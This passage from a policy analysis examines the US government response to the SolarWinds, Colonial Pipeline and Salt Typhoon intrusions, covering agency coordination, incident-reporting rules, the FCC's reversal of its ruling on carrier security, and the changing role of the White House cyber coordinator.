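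Officials at CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence described information sharing as slow, largely because of limits set by statute, according to SC Magazine's account of the auditors' review. Many exchanges went by ordinary email, written and sent by hand. Classification caused more delay, since police, intelligence analysts and companies could not all see the same material. A coordination group cannot waive the statutory limits or the classification rules. The restriction on Microsoft was easier to fix because it was in the company's contracts, which the government could rewrite.

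Half of the 24 large agencies in the review said that gaps in their logs, the automatic records of network activity, had slowed their response. At least six could not produce enough data to spot suspicious activity connected with Orion, and only nine could say confidently whether any had occurred. The intruders had arrived months before anyone looked, and some agencies had not kept logs for that long. As a result, GAO could not rule out that the Russians still had hidden access in January 2022, nine months after the coordination group disbanded. In a later review, GAO made 20 recommendations to 19 agencies, and one of the main ones was still to meet the federal logging requirements.

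Nineteen of the 24 agencies also did not report SolarWinds as a "major incident", a designation that would have triggered a report to Congress. Two of them had concluded that the intruders did not compromise any of their systems or data. Some argued that the incident did not meet the White House budget office's definition, and 16 gave no explanation. The other five agencies did report it, but the White House counted nine as compromised, so some agencies with Russian intruders on their networks probably never declared a major incident.

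Meeting that threshold also makes an incident significant under PPD-41, but the failure to report did little damage here because the National Security Council set up a coordination group anyway. Such a failure might matter more in a less famous case. None of the 23 civilian agencies reported the Exchange flaws as a major incident either. Franks took this as reassuring, but it is less so because not all of the agencies had kept good logs.

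### Why no agency saw it coming

Neuberger blamed a "lack of domestic visibility" in a February briefing, according to CRN's *SolarWinds Hacked From Inside U.S., 100+ Orgs Compromised*. The Russians launched the operation from servers inside the United States, largely out of the NSA's view. Smith told senators that this choice suggested the hackers were smart.

This explains much about the private victims but less about the nine agencies, because the government is allowed to monitor its own networks. Senator Ron Wyden pressed this point at the hearing. The Internal Revenue Service had installed Orion on a server with no internet connection, so the back door there could not contact the hackers. Sudhakar Ramakrishna, SolarWinds' chief executive, agreed that Orion did not need the internet for its regular work. Wyden argued that agencies would have been much safer, without any new surveillance,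 if they had followed the government's own advice on firewalls.

Mandia and Smith would say only that "it depends" whether a firewall would have helped. Mandia testified that his firm stages more than 600 mock attacks a year and that a firewall had never stopped one. That is a good argument against relying on firewalls in general, but a weaker one about this back door, which was harmless until it could connect to the hackers' servers. A firewall would have done less against the stolen passwords.

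The government sometimes finds problems before companies do. In April 2021, it discovered more flaws in Exchange and told Microsoft, which released patches, according to the White House's *Statement from Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber Emerging Technologies Anne Neuberger* (2021). But finding a flaw in a product is a different skill from noticing an intruder who logs in with a real employee's password.

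SolarWinds offers little support for the argument that overlapping agencies back each other up. The FBI, CISA and the NSA all missed the intrusion, and a private company caught it. Coordination clearly helped once the agencies knew where to look, particularly in narrowing 16,800 possible victims to fewer than 100, but it could not help before then because none of them had the relevant information to share.

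The Biden administration decided not to ask for new powers to monitor domestic networks for the time being. It preferred to help the few companies that can see across many networks, such as internet and cloud providers, share what they find. Smith went further and asked Congress to require firms like his to notify the government of attacks. Mandia agreed, on condition that the notices stayed confidential. He argued that a firm may have useful evidence about an attacker on the day it discovers a break-in but not know what it has lost for another three months.

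## What did Colonial Pipeline show about attacks on private companies?

Colonial Pipeline, a private company, moves gasoline, diesel and jet fuel through 5,500 miles of pipe between Texas and New Jersey. On Friday 7 May 2021 its staff found ransomware on its business computers. Criminals had locked its files and wanted money for the key. The company shut down the whole pipeline, which carried about 45 per cent of the East Coast's fuel, and restarted it the following Wednesday afternoon. In SolarWinds, federal agencies could give orders about their own networks, but here a company decided when to stop the fuel, whom to call and whether to pay, and the agencies had to adapt to its decisions.

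### Stopping the fuel

Much of what is publicly known about those decisions comes from Joseph Blount, then Colonial's chief executive. His 8 June 2021 testimony appears in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022).

The criminals belonged to a group called DarkSide. They got in through an old remote-access account that Colonial no longer meant to use and that required only a password. They copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours. When staff discovered the attack, a control-room supervisor ordered the shutdown, because nobody knew whether the intruders could also reach the computers that control the flow of fuel. Blount said the company probably did not know for days. A month later, its investigators had still found no evidence that the intruders had reached those computers.

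Krebs on Security (2021), a security news site, noted that some press reports gave another reason for the shutdown, related to the company's billing. Both explanations may be partly true. In either case, Colonial stopped the fuel as a precaution, and the ransomware did not stop it by itself. No federal agency seems to have had a say in the decision.

Colonial had never shut down the entire system before, apart from a couple of hours at the start of 2000. In case the attack was also physical, staff drove 29,000 miles along the route looking for damage. They read the gauges by hand and kept the pipe under pressure so that it could restart sooner.

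### Who knew, and when

Colonial called the FBI's Atlanta office within hours. The office brought in colleagues in San Francisco who specialised in DarkSide, and told the company it would include CISA in a call that day. CISA joined the call just after noon. Colonial also hired Mandiant, an investigations firm then part of FireEye, and contacted the Energy Department, the federal pipeline safety regulator and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.

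Colonial did not call CISA. Brandon Wales, CISA's acting director, told senators this on 11 May and said he doubted the company would have called if the FBI had not stepped in. When asked, he agreed that this was a problem, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. In June, Colonial's CEO, Joseph Blount, told Congress that the company would have called CISA itself if the FBI had not, according to Breaking Defense's *Pipeline CEO Defends Company's Cyber Info Sharing* (2021).

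We can't know whether Colonial would have contacted CISA itself, because the FBI promised in their first conversation to bring CISA in. Blount's explanation, that a second call would have wasted time on a day when he had many agencies to notify, is reasonable. The FBI notified CISA within hours, as PPD-41 requires of whichever agency hears first, so the report to one agency reached another as it should.

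Sharing the technical details went less well. Four days after the attack, CISA still lacked the information it needed to tell other companies how to detect and block the same ransomware, according to Breaking Defense's *CISA Lacks Key Data on Colonial Hack* (2021). Wales told senators that the delay was unsurprising because the responders had been at work only since the weekend. In the meantime, CISA could give DarkSide's other potential victims little information specific to this attack.

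Blount described the sharing more favorably. He said Colonial gave the FBI and CISA "indications of compromise", such as the internet addresses the attackers had used, and CISA published them for other pipeline companies. He also said CISA's notices used the evidence that the FBI was comfortable releasing, which is a small example of the conflict between investigation and recovery. Blount was not on those calls, so his account of them is second-hand.

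### Paying the ransom

On the evening of 7 May, Blount decided to negotiate. The company paid about 75 bitcoins, then worth $4.4 million, the next day.

The FBI and CISA advise victims not to pay, because each payment gives criminals a reason to attack someone else. Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, knew the advice but believed the decision was the company's alone. He did not describe consulting any official about it, and he thought the FBI had not discussed the ransom with his staff on the first day. Colonial's emergency plan did not cover ransoms. Its negotiators checked repeatedly that DarkSide was not on the Treasury's sanctions list, since paying a sanctioned group would have been illegal.

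It is unclear whether the payment shortened the shutdown. Mandiant later told the company that its backups were good, but checking them took days, and Blount did not want to wait. The key that DarkSide supplied worked "to some degree". A month later, Colonial was still bringing back seven finance systems. Blount's best argument is that paying gave him another way to recover when he did not yet know how bad the damage was. Some of the harm from paying fell on DarkSide's later victims, who had no part in the decision.

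On 7 June the Department of Justice announced that it had seized 63.7 of the bitcoins, about 85 per cent. They were worth only $2.3 million by then, because the price of bitcoin had fallen by more than a third in a month. Agents followed the payment through bitcoin's public ledger to an address for which the FBI held the private key, which works roughly like a password. The department did not say how the FBI had obtained the key.

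Lisa Monaco, who had presented PPD-41 to the public in 2016 and was by then deputy attorney general, said the seizure showed the value of telling law enforcement early, which it probably did in this case. Senator Rob Portman warned that the Justice Department would not be able to recover the ransom in other cases, so a company should not pay in the hope of getting the money back.

### Why the Energy Department led

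The White House assembled an interagency team on the Friday night. Officials called the Energy Department "the lead agency for incident response in this case", according to a White House briefing. That description was somewhat loose, because PPD-41 gives sector agencies no lead role. The FBI still led the investigation, and Energy led the effort to get fuel moving again.

That division made sense because most of the harm came from the fuel shortage. Drivers queued, stations ran dry and, Blount recalled, some people filled garbage bags with gasoline. The Energy Department is the sector agency for oil and gas, and it has working relationships with the companies and states that would have to find other supplies.

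The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), best known for screening airline passengers, regulated pipeline security. Congress gave it authority over transport security, including pipelines, after the September 11 attacks. TSA was not responsible for keeping fuel flowing. Before the Colonial attack, it had only voluntary cybersecurity guidelines for pipelines and did not track whether companies followed them.

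Blount praised the arrangement with the Department of Energy more than anything else in the federal response. Colonial gave one regular briefing through the department, and the other regulators listened in, so the company didn't have to brief each one separately. He said the FBI and CISA handled the investigative side. Colonial had hired Mandiant to restore its systems, so CISA seems to have done less of the repair work than the term "asset response" suggests.

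Several agencies then used their regulatory powers to move fuel by other routes:

- **Trucks:** On Sunday 9 May the administration let drivers carrying fuel work longer hours in 17 states and the District of Columbia. On Tuesday the Transportation Department said that 10 states could allow heavier loads, according to Energy Connects' *White House Faces Rising Pressure as Gasoline Shortages Grow*.
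- **Fuel standards:** The Environmental Protection Agency suspended limits on how easily gasoline may evaporate in Maryland, Pennsylvania, Virginia and the District of Columbia until 18 May, The Washington Times (2021) reported. Suppliers could then sell fuel that would normally break the local rules.
- **Pipeline staff:** The Transportation Department temporarily relaxed enforcement of its qualification rules for pipeline operators, a step listed in the White House's *The Biden-Harris Administration Has Launched an All-of-Government Effort* (2021).
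- **Ships:** The Jones Act reserves cargo between American ports for American ships. The Secretary of Homeland Security waived it for one company carrying fuel from the Gulf Coast to the East Coast, as announced in Psaki (2021), in *Statement by Press Secretary Jen Psaki on Restart of Colonial Pipeline*.

One energy analyst called fuel waivers a fairly standard response to a supply disruption. The Jones Act waiver came as the pipeline was restarting, so it can't have done much to ease the worst days of the shortage. Still, neither the FBI nor CISA could have issued any of these orders. This is a decent argument for including sector agencies in the response, even though a victim must then talk to more people.

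### Mandatory rules for pipelines

At the June hearing, Senator Maggie Hassan asked whether Colonial had considered the harm an attack might do to the public when it set its security budget. Blount said he "would not say that we approached it that way". A company that bears only part of the cost of a shutdown will probably spend too little on preventing one, which is the main argument for regulation.

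In the same month as the attack, TSA used its emergency powers to require critical pipeline operators to report cyberattacks to CISA, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and compare their defences with federal recommendations. A second directive required them to take specific protective measures. TSA has since issued more than twenty cybersecurity directives for pipelines and railways, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026).

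The reporting requirement would have changed little at Colonial. Blount told senators that his company had done almost exactly what the new directive asked, and CISA knew about the attack on the first day. Rules on remote access could have mattered more, because a second login check on the old account would probably have made the stolen password useless. Senator Ron Johnson doubted that federal agencies could keep such standards up to date and preferred private certification tied to insurance rates. That approach might adapt faster, but it would not reach a company that went without insurance.

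In November 2024, TSA proposed a permanent rule that would cover about 293 pipeline, rail and bus operators, 115 of them pipelines. As of June 2026, TSA had not finished the rule, so five years after the attack the main security requirements for pipelines still came from emergency directives.

### The 2022 incident-reporting law

Congress went further with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which will require organisations in critical industries to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. If a company does not report, CISA can request information, then issue a subpoena, then refer the matter to the attorney general.

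The law would have required Colonial to report the ransom by Sunday 9 May and the attack by Monday morning, the day before Wales told senators what information CISA still lacked. The first report might have contained little, since Colonial itself knew little by then. CISA proposes to let companies file early and add details later. CISA had no right to the information in 2021. The law would have given it one, but CISA might not have received the technical details any sooner.

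The deadlines do not yet bind anyone because CISA has not finalized the rule they depend on. CISA published a proposal in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025, and then missed targets in May and September 2026. It blamed several lapses in government funding, according to CyberScoop's *Industry's message on CIRCIA*. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The review can take up to 90 days, until the end of December. The text is not public, so nobody outside government can tell how much CISA has changed its proposal.

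Mascellino writes that only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA for now, though TSA's directives impose a similar duty on critical pipeline operators. Everyone else can report voluntarily.

### Is it one report too many?

Industry's main complaint is that companies already report the same incidents to other agencies. A federal council counted 52 reporting requirements in effect or proposed in 2023, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Regulatory Reset?* (2025). The Congressional Research Service compared three sets of rules from within Homeland Security alone:

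| Agency | Who must report | Where reports go | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | About 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors | CISA | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a ransom payment | Final rule under White House review |
| TSA | About 293 pipeline, rail and bus operators | CISA | 24 hours | Proposed, unfinished as of June 2026 |
| Coast Guard | American-flagged ships, ports and offshore facilities | National Response Center, a federal emergency hotline | "Without delay" | In force since July 2025 |

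A pipeline terminal at a port could fall under all three, each with its own definition of a reportable incident. The Congressional Research Service could not determine how many facilities fall under all three.

The expected number of reports is also disputed. EEI (2025), which represents electric utilities, testified that one member company expected to file roughly 65,000 reports by 2033 under the proposed rule. CISA had estimated a little over 200,000 from all companies. One utility is unlikely to account for a third of the national total, so either CISA's estimate was much too low or the company read the definition very broadly. Either would be a reason to clarify the definition.

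The reporting proposal covers incidents with a substantial effect, such as a serious loss of data or a major disruption. Probing a firewall would not normally qualify. Tim Pospisil, the security chief of a Nebraska power utility, feared having to report "every time some foreign entity tickles our firewall", which seems exaggerated.

Supporters of the law reply that Congress passed it partly to fix the duplication. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2025) argued that the law makes CISA a central hub that can pass reports on to other agencies, though they too thought the proposed rule was too broad. A company can skip the CISA report if it must send substantially similar information to another federal agency on a similar timetable, and that agency has an agreement to share it with CISA. In September 2026 Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, said that "a lot of attention"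 had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

This reply is sound in principle, but little has been done so far to put it into practice. The proposal did not identify any existing requirement that would qualify for the exception. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) observed in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* that CISA did not commit to loosening the "substantially similar" test at its June town halls. Companies will get relief only if CISA signs sharing agreements with the other regulators. Colonial's experience suggests this is feasible, since the Energy Department got the agencies onto one briefing within days when fuel was running out.

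## Why was the response to Salt Typhoon split?

TSA ordered pipeline companies to improve their security within weeks of the Colonial Pipeline attack. Telephone and internet carriers still face no comparable federal order two years after Salt Typhoon's long and damaging breach of their networks became public.

Salt Typhoon is the name American officials use for the Chinese state hackers behind that breach. The Wall Street Journal made the intrusions public in September 2024, and China denies involvement. The FBI, CISA and the intelligence agencies worked on the case together, much as PPD-41 prescribes. The carriers' regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), decided whether carriers had to secure their networks. It ruled in January 2025 that they did, then reversed itself ten months later. An expert review board was supposed to explain what had gone wrong, but its members lost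 their posts before they could report.

### What the hackers took

In December 2024 the White House confirmed that the hackers had breached at least eight American carriers in an operation lasting more than two years (Axios, *At least 8 U.S. telcos compromised in Chinese hack, White House says*, 2024). Officials added a ninth later that month. The breached carriers included Verizon, AT&T and Lumen (Gallagher, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, 2026).

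Later estimates are much larger. Axios' *FCC rolls back telecom cybersecurity rules* (2025) gives a figure of at least 600 organisations in more than 80 countries. MeriTalk reported that Senator Maria Cantwell, citing federal officials, put the American share at 200 or more. These figures are consistent with the count of nine because the hackers also targeted other industries, including transport and hotels.

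The hackers stole the calls and texts of a small number of carefully chosen people. They intercepted correspondence of senior figures in both 2024 presidential campaigns, including Donald Trump and JD Vance. They also had access to carriers' records, which can show who called whom and where a phone was. Cantwell wrote that they could locate "almost every American". Neuberger, who had led the White House response to SolarWinds, said the government did not believe the hackers had reached classified communications.

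The most sensitive target may have been the carriers' wiretap systems. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires carriers to build networks that police and intelligence agencies can wiretap with a court order. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2024 that the hackers may have reached the systems that handle wiretap requests, according to Claims Journal's *Chinese Hackers Breached Eight US Telecom Providers, White House Says* (2024). The Congressional Research Service later wrote that the hackers were under investigation for stealing law enforcement information, among other things. If a foreign spy agency can see which numbers the FBI is tapping, it can work out which of its own agents the FBI has found. The FBI was therefore investigating a possible theft of its own secrets.

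The hackers used publicly known flaws that carriers had not fixed. In February 2026, Michael Machtinger, an FBI cyber intelligence official, told a conference that basic weaknesses still let intruders in (CyberScoop, 2026). The protections he recommended included end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message so that the carrier cannot read it. That would protect messages from an intruder in the carrier's network, but it would also prevent investigators from reading them through a court-ordered wiretap there.

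### What the coordination group could and couldn't do

Investigators started work in late spring 2024. The White House reportedly formed a coordination group on 8 October (Congressional Research Service, 2024), at least three months into the investigation and about two weeks after the first press report. The Nightly's *White House forms emergency team to deal with China espionage hack* describes a meeting of deputy secretaries setting up the group, and this fits one of PPD-41's five triggers. The group's job was to give every agency the same view of what the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were doing. The White House also met with telecom executives on 22 November, and by December the group was meeting daily.

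The group could not force the carriers to search their equipment, disconnect routers, replace old hardware or let federal responders in. After SolarWinds, CISA had ordered civilian agencies to disconnect Orion by the next day. For the carriers, CISA, the NSA and the FBI instead published a guide on 3 December 2024 with agencies from Australia, Canada and New Zealand, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Salt Typhoon Cyberattacks*. The guide advised carriers to keep logs, list the devices on their networks and change default passwords. Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) reported that officials confirmed the same day that the hackers still had access and that nobody yet knew the full extent of the intrusions.

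The advice helped. The ninth carrier came to light after the government described the hackers' techniques and how to spot them, The Record reported in *US adds 9th telecom company to list of known Salt Typhoon targets*. But that also means the carrier had gone unidentified for months while the agencies investigated its competitors.

Federal power to give carriers orders might not have removed the hackers faster. People familiar with the investigation told The Nightly that eviction was hard because there was no clear entry point to close. T-Mobile's experience suggests that thorough searching mattered more. Its security chief, Jeff Simon, and his staff spent months searching for suspicious activity in 2024. They traced it to a system in a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and then Simon and three colleagues cut its cable, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to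 expel Chinese hackers* (2026). Officials would have needed the results of that search before they could order the cut. Orders would probably have done more good if they had made carriers fix known flaws before anyone exploited them.

Machtinger said companies that worked early with the FBI and CISA limited the damage best. He may well be right, but he was speaking for the FBI, and companies that call for help early may already have been better run.

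### Allied advisories and sanctions

The NSA's main public contribution was technical. On 27 August 2025, it joined the FBI, CISA and agencies from 12 partner nations in publishing a detailed account of the hackers' methods, which drew on information from private firms, according to Perkins Coie. Working with allies made sense because the campaign reached more than 80 countries, and carriers everywhere buy similar equipment and leave the same flaws unfixed. But the account came late, eleven months after the public first heard of the intrusions.

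The Treasury worked on punishment. On 17 January 2025 it sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, a Chinese company that it accused of direct involvement in Salt Typhoon. Sanctions are quick, need no cooperation from carriers, and warn other contractors that Washington may name them too. But a company that works for Chinese intelligence probably has little money or business in the United States to lose, and freezing its assets does not remove hackers who are already inside a network.

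### The FCC's ruling and its reversal

On 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC adopted a ruling based on the 1994 wiretap law. Section 105 of that law says a carrier must ensure that any interception "within its switching premises" takes place only with lawful authority. The FCC read this as a duty to keep out anyone else, including hackers. It concluded that a carrier was unlikely to meet this duty without basic measures such as limiting staff access by role, changing default passwords and requiring a second login check, and that failing to patch known flaws would also appear to breach it. The FCC wanted these measures across the whole company because an intruder who gets into an office computer may be able to reach the wiretap equipment from there.

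The ruling took effect at once. It came with a proposal for more detailed rules that would have required carriers, broadcasters, satellite companies and others to write and carry out security plans.

The FCC rescinded both on 20 November 2025 by two votes to one. Its order, *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), makes a fairly strong legal case against the ruling. The law refers to a carrier's switching premises, which are only part of its network. Courts have mostly taken "interception" to mean capturing a message in transit, which would leave out stored records. The FCC also concluded that it could enforce this law only through formal rules, which require public comment, and the earlier commissioners had not sought comment on the ruling.

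The order's practical objections are more debatable. The majority called the ruling vague, because it did not tell carriers which flaws to fix first, and inflexible, because it treated small carriers like national ones. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, added that officials had warned him that regulation would discourage companies from cooperating. In USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), the carriers' trade associations argued that the reversal preserved the agility they need against complex threats. These arguments have some merit, since a company that fears a penalty may tell the government less. But changing default passwords is simple, so agility is a poor reason to leave it optional.

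Commissioner Anna Gomez, who dissented, pointed out that voluntary cooperation was already the policy when the hackers got in. She also proposed redoing the rules with public comment, and the majority declined. That refusal is the hardest part of the decision to defend, because the majority objected that the ruling had skipped public comment, then withdrew the proposal that would have invited it. The majority said it preferred targeted measures, such as new security requirements for undersea cables. Gomez replied that none of those would have stopped Salt Typhoon.

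Most of the evidence that cooperation is working comes from the carriers. In an October 2025 letter, their associations described faster patching, tighter access controls, more searching for intruders and a new body for sharing threat information. Carriers had done these things "where practical and commensurate with the risk". The improvements may be real, but the FCC's order describes no inspection that would confirm them, and Gomez complained that the order set no milestones the public could use to judge progress.

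The reversal may also be legally defective. In July 2026, at Cantwell's request, GAO's lawyers reviewed it and decided that it was a rule, which the law required the FCC to submit to Congress before it took effect. The FCC had not done so. It had argued that the reversal merely settled a legal question, much as a court would, and restored the earlier position. GAO's *Federal Communications Commission—Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) rejected that reasoning because the reversal set policy for every carrier.

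GAO cannot strike down the reversal, and it is unclear whether the FCC has since submitted it to Congress. If it does, Congress will have 60 days to disapprove it through a special procedure, though the president could veto the disapproval. GAO's reasoning also raises a problem for the original ruling, which its lawyers thought was in effect a rule too.

### Congress and the 2022 warning

Members of Congress asked the carriers and agencies for information, but Congress has not passed security requirements for carriers. Senator Ron Wyden argues that it might have done so in time if CISA had been more open. A report commissioned by CISA warned in June 2022 of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks. CISA briefed Wyden's office on it in 2023 but kept it from the public for four years, until it emerged in a lawsuit.

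Wyden's claim that publication could have prevented the breach is doubtful. One weakness in the 2022 report was SS7, an old protocol that carriers use to route calls and texts between their networks. Two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not get in through SS7, although one said they had used it for early reconnaissance. The breach also drew far more publicity than any consultant's report would have, yet two years later Congress has still not set mandatory standards. Wyden's objection to the secrecy itself is stronger. A report like this could help attackers, but keeping it secret left carriers' customers and most legislators unaware of the danger.

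The main proposal now is for voluntary best practices. In September 2026, Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill to set up a working group of carriers, suppliers, experts and agencies inside the Commerce Department to write them. The group would have 18 months to do so and would revisit the practices every two years or after a major incident (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). Cruz contends that fixed federal mandates go out of date quickly, which is a reasonable worry about detailed technical rules but less so about rules on patching and passwords.

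Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 18 November while Democrats boycotted the meeting, so its prospects are uncertain, according to *Senate Republicans advance FCC nominee, slate of cyber bills* (Johnson, 2026). Even if the bill became law by the end of the year, the best practices might not appear until mid-2028.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, after SolarWinds. Its members were senior officials from agencies such as the FBI, CISA and the NSA, along with security experts from private companies. They studied major incidents and published what they learned, much as the National Transportation Safety Board does after a plane crash. Under Biden's order, the Secretary of Homeland Security was to convene the board after any incident that led to a coordination group, as Salt Typhoon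 did. But the members had other jobs and could not issue subpoenas.

The board's April 2024 report on Microsoft is the best example of what it could do despite its limits. In 2023 hackers linked to China obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, which let them forge proof of identity and read other people's email. Their victims included the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the American ambassador in Beijing. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. It also found that Microsoft left a mistaken explanation of the theft on its website for months and corrected it only after the board asked repeatedly. The FBI and CISA would find it awkward to publish such findings because they depend on Microsoft's goodwill in the next incident.

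In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, saying it wanted to stop the misuse of resources. They included the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was then examining Salt Typhoon. The dismissals did not single out this inquiry, and a new administration can reasonably want its own advisers. The board also had a real weakness, since some members worked for competitors of the companies it reviewed. But the department could have replaced those members, or let the board finish its work on Salt Typhoon first.

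The board studied past incidents and did not defend networks, so it is hard to support the claim in *US Hacked After Trump Fires Cyber Security Board* (Puri, 2026), a campaigning newsletter article, that the dismissals were to blame for later attacks. More likely, the dismissals meant that other carriers learned less. For instance, the public learned about T-Mobile's cable from reporters in August 2026, about two years after the event.

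### Are the hackers gone?

In December 2024 Neuberger said the hackers were still inside the breached systems, The Record reported. By May 2025 industry representatives were describing their networks as clear, but people with knowledge of the investigations were not convinced, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI awaits signal that Salt Typhoon is fully excised from telecom firms* (2025). Later that year Brett Leatherman, the FBI's top cyber official, called the hackers "largely contained" and "dormant" in the carriers' networks, as CyberScoop reported in *Top FBI cyber official*. By that description, the hackers had still not been removed.

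The evidence from 2026 is less specific. In February, Machtinger said the threat was "still very, very much ongoing", but he was speaking of both the group and the rest of Chinese intelligence. His remark therefore does not show whether the hackers are still in any particular American carrier.

In August, a bipartisan House inquiry found that three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept large operations in the United States after regulators denied or revoked their licences (Select Committee on the CCP, *Stranger Pings*, 2026). *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of their networks appeared in routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used. This is suggestive, but a route alone does not show that the carrier helped, because internet traffic passes through many companies' networks. No official appears to have said publicly that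 all nine American carriers are clear of Salt Typhoon.

No agency is clearly responsible for confirming that the hackers have left a carrier's network. The FBI is responsible for pursuing them, but it relies on the carriers to tell it when they are gone. CISA leads on recovery, but it can inspect a carrier's network only if invited. The FCC has disclaimed the authority it might have used to demand proof. In practice, each carrier decides when its network is clean. Under the Warner–Cruz bill, outside assessors could certify a carrier's security practices, but only if the carrier chose to apply.

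## Who directs the response from the White House?

Agencies sometimes disagree during an attack, and some tasks belong to none of them, such as checking that Salt Typhoon has left a carrier's network. Only the White House can resolve either problem, and the official responsible for doing so has changed several times. A cybersecurity coordinator on the National Security Council staff had the job from 2009 until the first Trump administration abolished the post in 2018. Under President Biden, two officials could claim the job. Since late November 2026, the acting National Cyber Director has been Jay Clayton, who is also Director of National Intelligence and head of the administration's AI task force.

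### The coordinator, 2009 to 2018

President Obama created the coordinator's post to align the agencies' work and mediate their disputes, according to Segal (2018) in *Cyber Week Review*, but CyberScoop traced the post back to George W. Bush. CyberScoop also reported that the coordinator managed how the Pentagon carried out its cyber operations. From 2016 the coordinator chaired PPD-41's Cyber Response Group.

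Rob Joyce, the last coordinator, was on loan from the NSA and returned there in May 2018 after 14 months. Within days, an aide to John Bolton, the new national security adviser, emailed staff that the post was ending to "streamline authority" for the senior directors who ran most of the council's teams. In his own memo, Bolton called the post unnecessary because cybersecurity was already a "core function" of the national security team (UPI, 2018). According to Lincoln Daily News' *Trump scraps cyber czar post after first appointee leaves*, a council spokesman said the two senior directors for cyber policy sat near each other and could coordinate in real time.

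Two directors who sit next to each other can coordinate the council's own staff, but that does little to settle a dispute between the FBI and the NSA, which was the harder part of the coordinator's job. Rosenzweig and Reiss (2018) made this objection sarcastically in *Bolton's Magnificent Idea*, pretending to agree that the agencies needed no coordination. Senator Mark Warner said he could not see how removing the top cyber official in the White House would make the country safer, according to IAPP's *Trump administration scraps top cybersecurity position*.

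Bolton's critics probably overstated how much authority disappeared with the cyber coordinator post. Joyce was a special assistant to the president, a rank that senior directors often hold too, and he could not give orders to an agency head. The timing was harder to defend because the council had just lost Tom Bossert, the homeland security adviser (Axios, *White House eliminates cyber coordinator post*, 2018). Two of the people agencies would have called in a crisis left within weeks of each other.

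### The case for a stronger office

Congress set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in 2018 to propose a national cyber strategy. In its March 2020 *CSC Final Report*, the commission said that "no single voice" had the power to harmonise the agencies' policies, budgets and responsibilities, so departments competed for resources and authority. The commission wanted a National Cyber Director in the Executive Office of the President, subject to Senate confirmation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cyberspace Solarium Commission*. A post created by law would also be harder to abolish.

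The commission expected better organisation to bring "speed and agility", but it did not measure this gain. It also thought Congress was too fragmented to oversee cybersecurity well, and asked each chamber to put the subject under one committee. Congress created the director but largely kept its existing committee structure.

### What the 2021 law allows

Congress created the post of National Cyber Director on 1 January 2021, when it overrode President Trump's veto of a defence bill he had opposed for other reasons. Under the U.S. Code's *National Cyber Director*, the director is the president's principal adviser on coordinating cybersecurity policy and strategy. The director also reviews agencies' budget proposals every year and advises agency heads whether the proposals fit the national strategy, but cannot block those that don't.

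For major incidents, the director leads the coordination of "integrated incident response", which in practice means getting agencies to write joint plans with clear lines of authority, rehearse them and keep them up to date. The director also drafts operational priorities and plans for the president to approve, and must ensure that agencies follow them during an incident. The law covers incidents with a harmful "purpose or effect", so a faulty software update that accidentally stopped hospitals from working would arguably count.

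The law then rules out most of what "directing a response" would normally mean. The director may not direct or interfere with:

- a criminal or national security investigation, an arrest, a search, a seizure or an operation to disrupt attackers
- a military operation
- diplomatic or consular work
- an intelligence activity or operation

Nor may the director change the classification of intelligence, and every agency head keeps the operational powers they had before.

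In the water utility case, the director could not have overruled the FBI, CISA or the NSA on the morning of the break-in. But a year earlier, the director could have drafted a rule limiting how long agents may watch an intruder near chlorine controls, say to 48 hours, and asked the president to approve it. If the president had approved it, the director would have had a legal duty to see that the agencies followed it.

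The director also cannot set up a coordination group alone, because PPD-41 provides five ways to form one and none involves the director's office, which did not exist when Obama signed the directive. The office therefore has most of its power before an incident starts. The obvious place for such a rule is the unfinished revision of the national response plan.

### Two officials under Biden

When Chris Inglis, a former NSA deputy director, took office as the first National Cyber Director in July 2021, Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, was already doing part of the job. She had led the White House response to SolarWinds.

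Their roles overlapped because Congress made the director responsible for coordinating incident response but let the director offer only "advice and consultation" to the National Security Council and its staff, "for their consideration". The council's staff still ran the meetings where agencies settled disputes. They also handled military and intelligence operations, which the director may not direct. An agency head who wanted a decision in a crisis had good reason to go to Neuberger first. Reporters wrote about friction between the two offices, which this arrangement made likely.

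The two offices divided the work to some extent. Neuberger dealt with incidents and foreign governments, while the director's office worked on strategy, budgets and the cyber workforce. This made sense because someone who spends every week on the latest intrusion will probably never finish a long-term plan. But the official with a legal duty to make agencies follow the plans was not running the response. During Salt Typhoon, Harry Coker was National Cyber Director, but Neuberger told the public how many carriers the hackers had breached.

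### Sean Cairncross and the AI disputes
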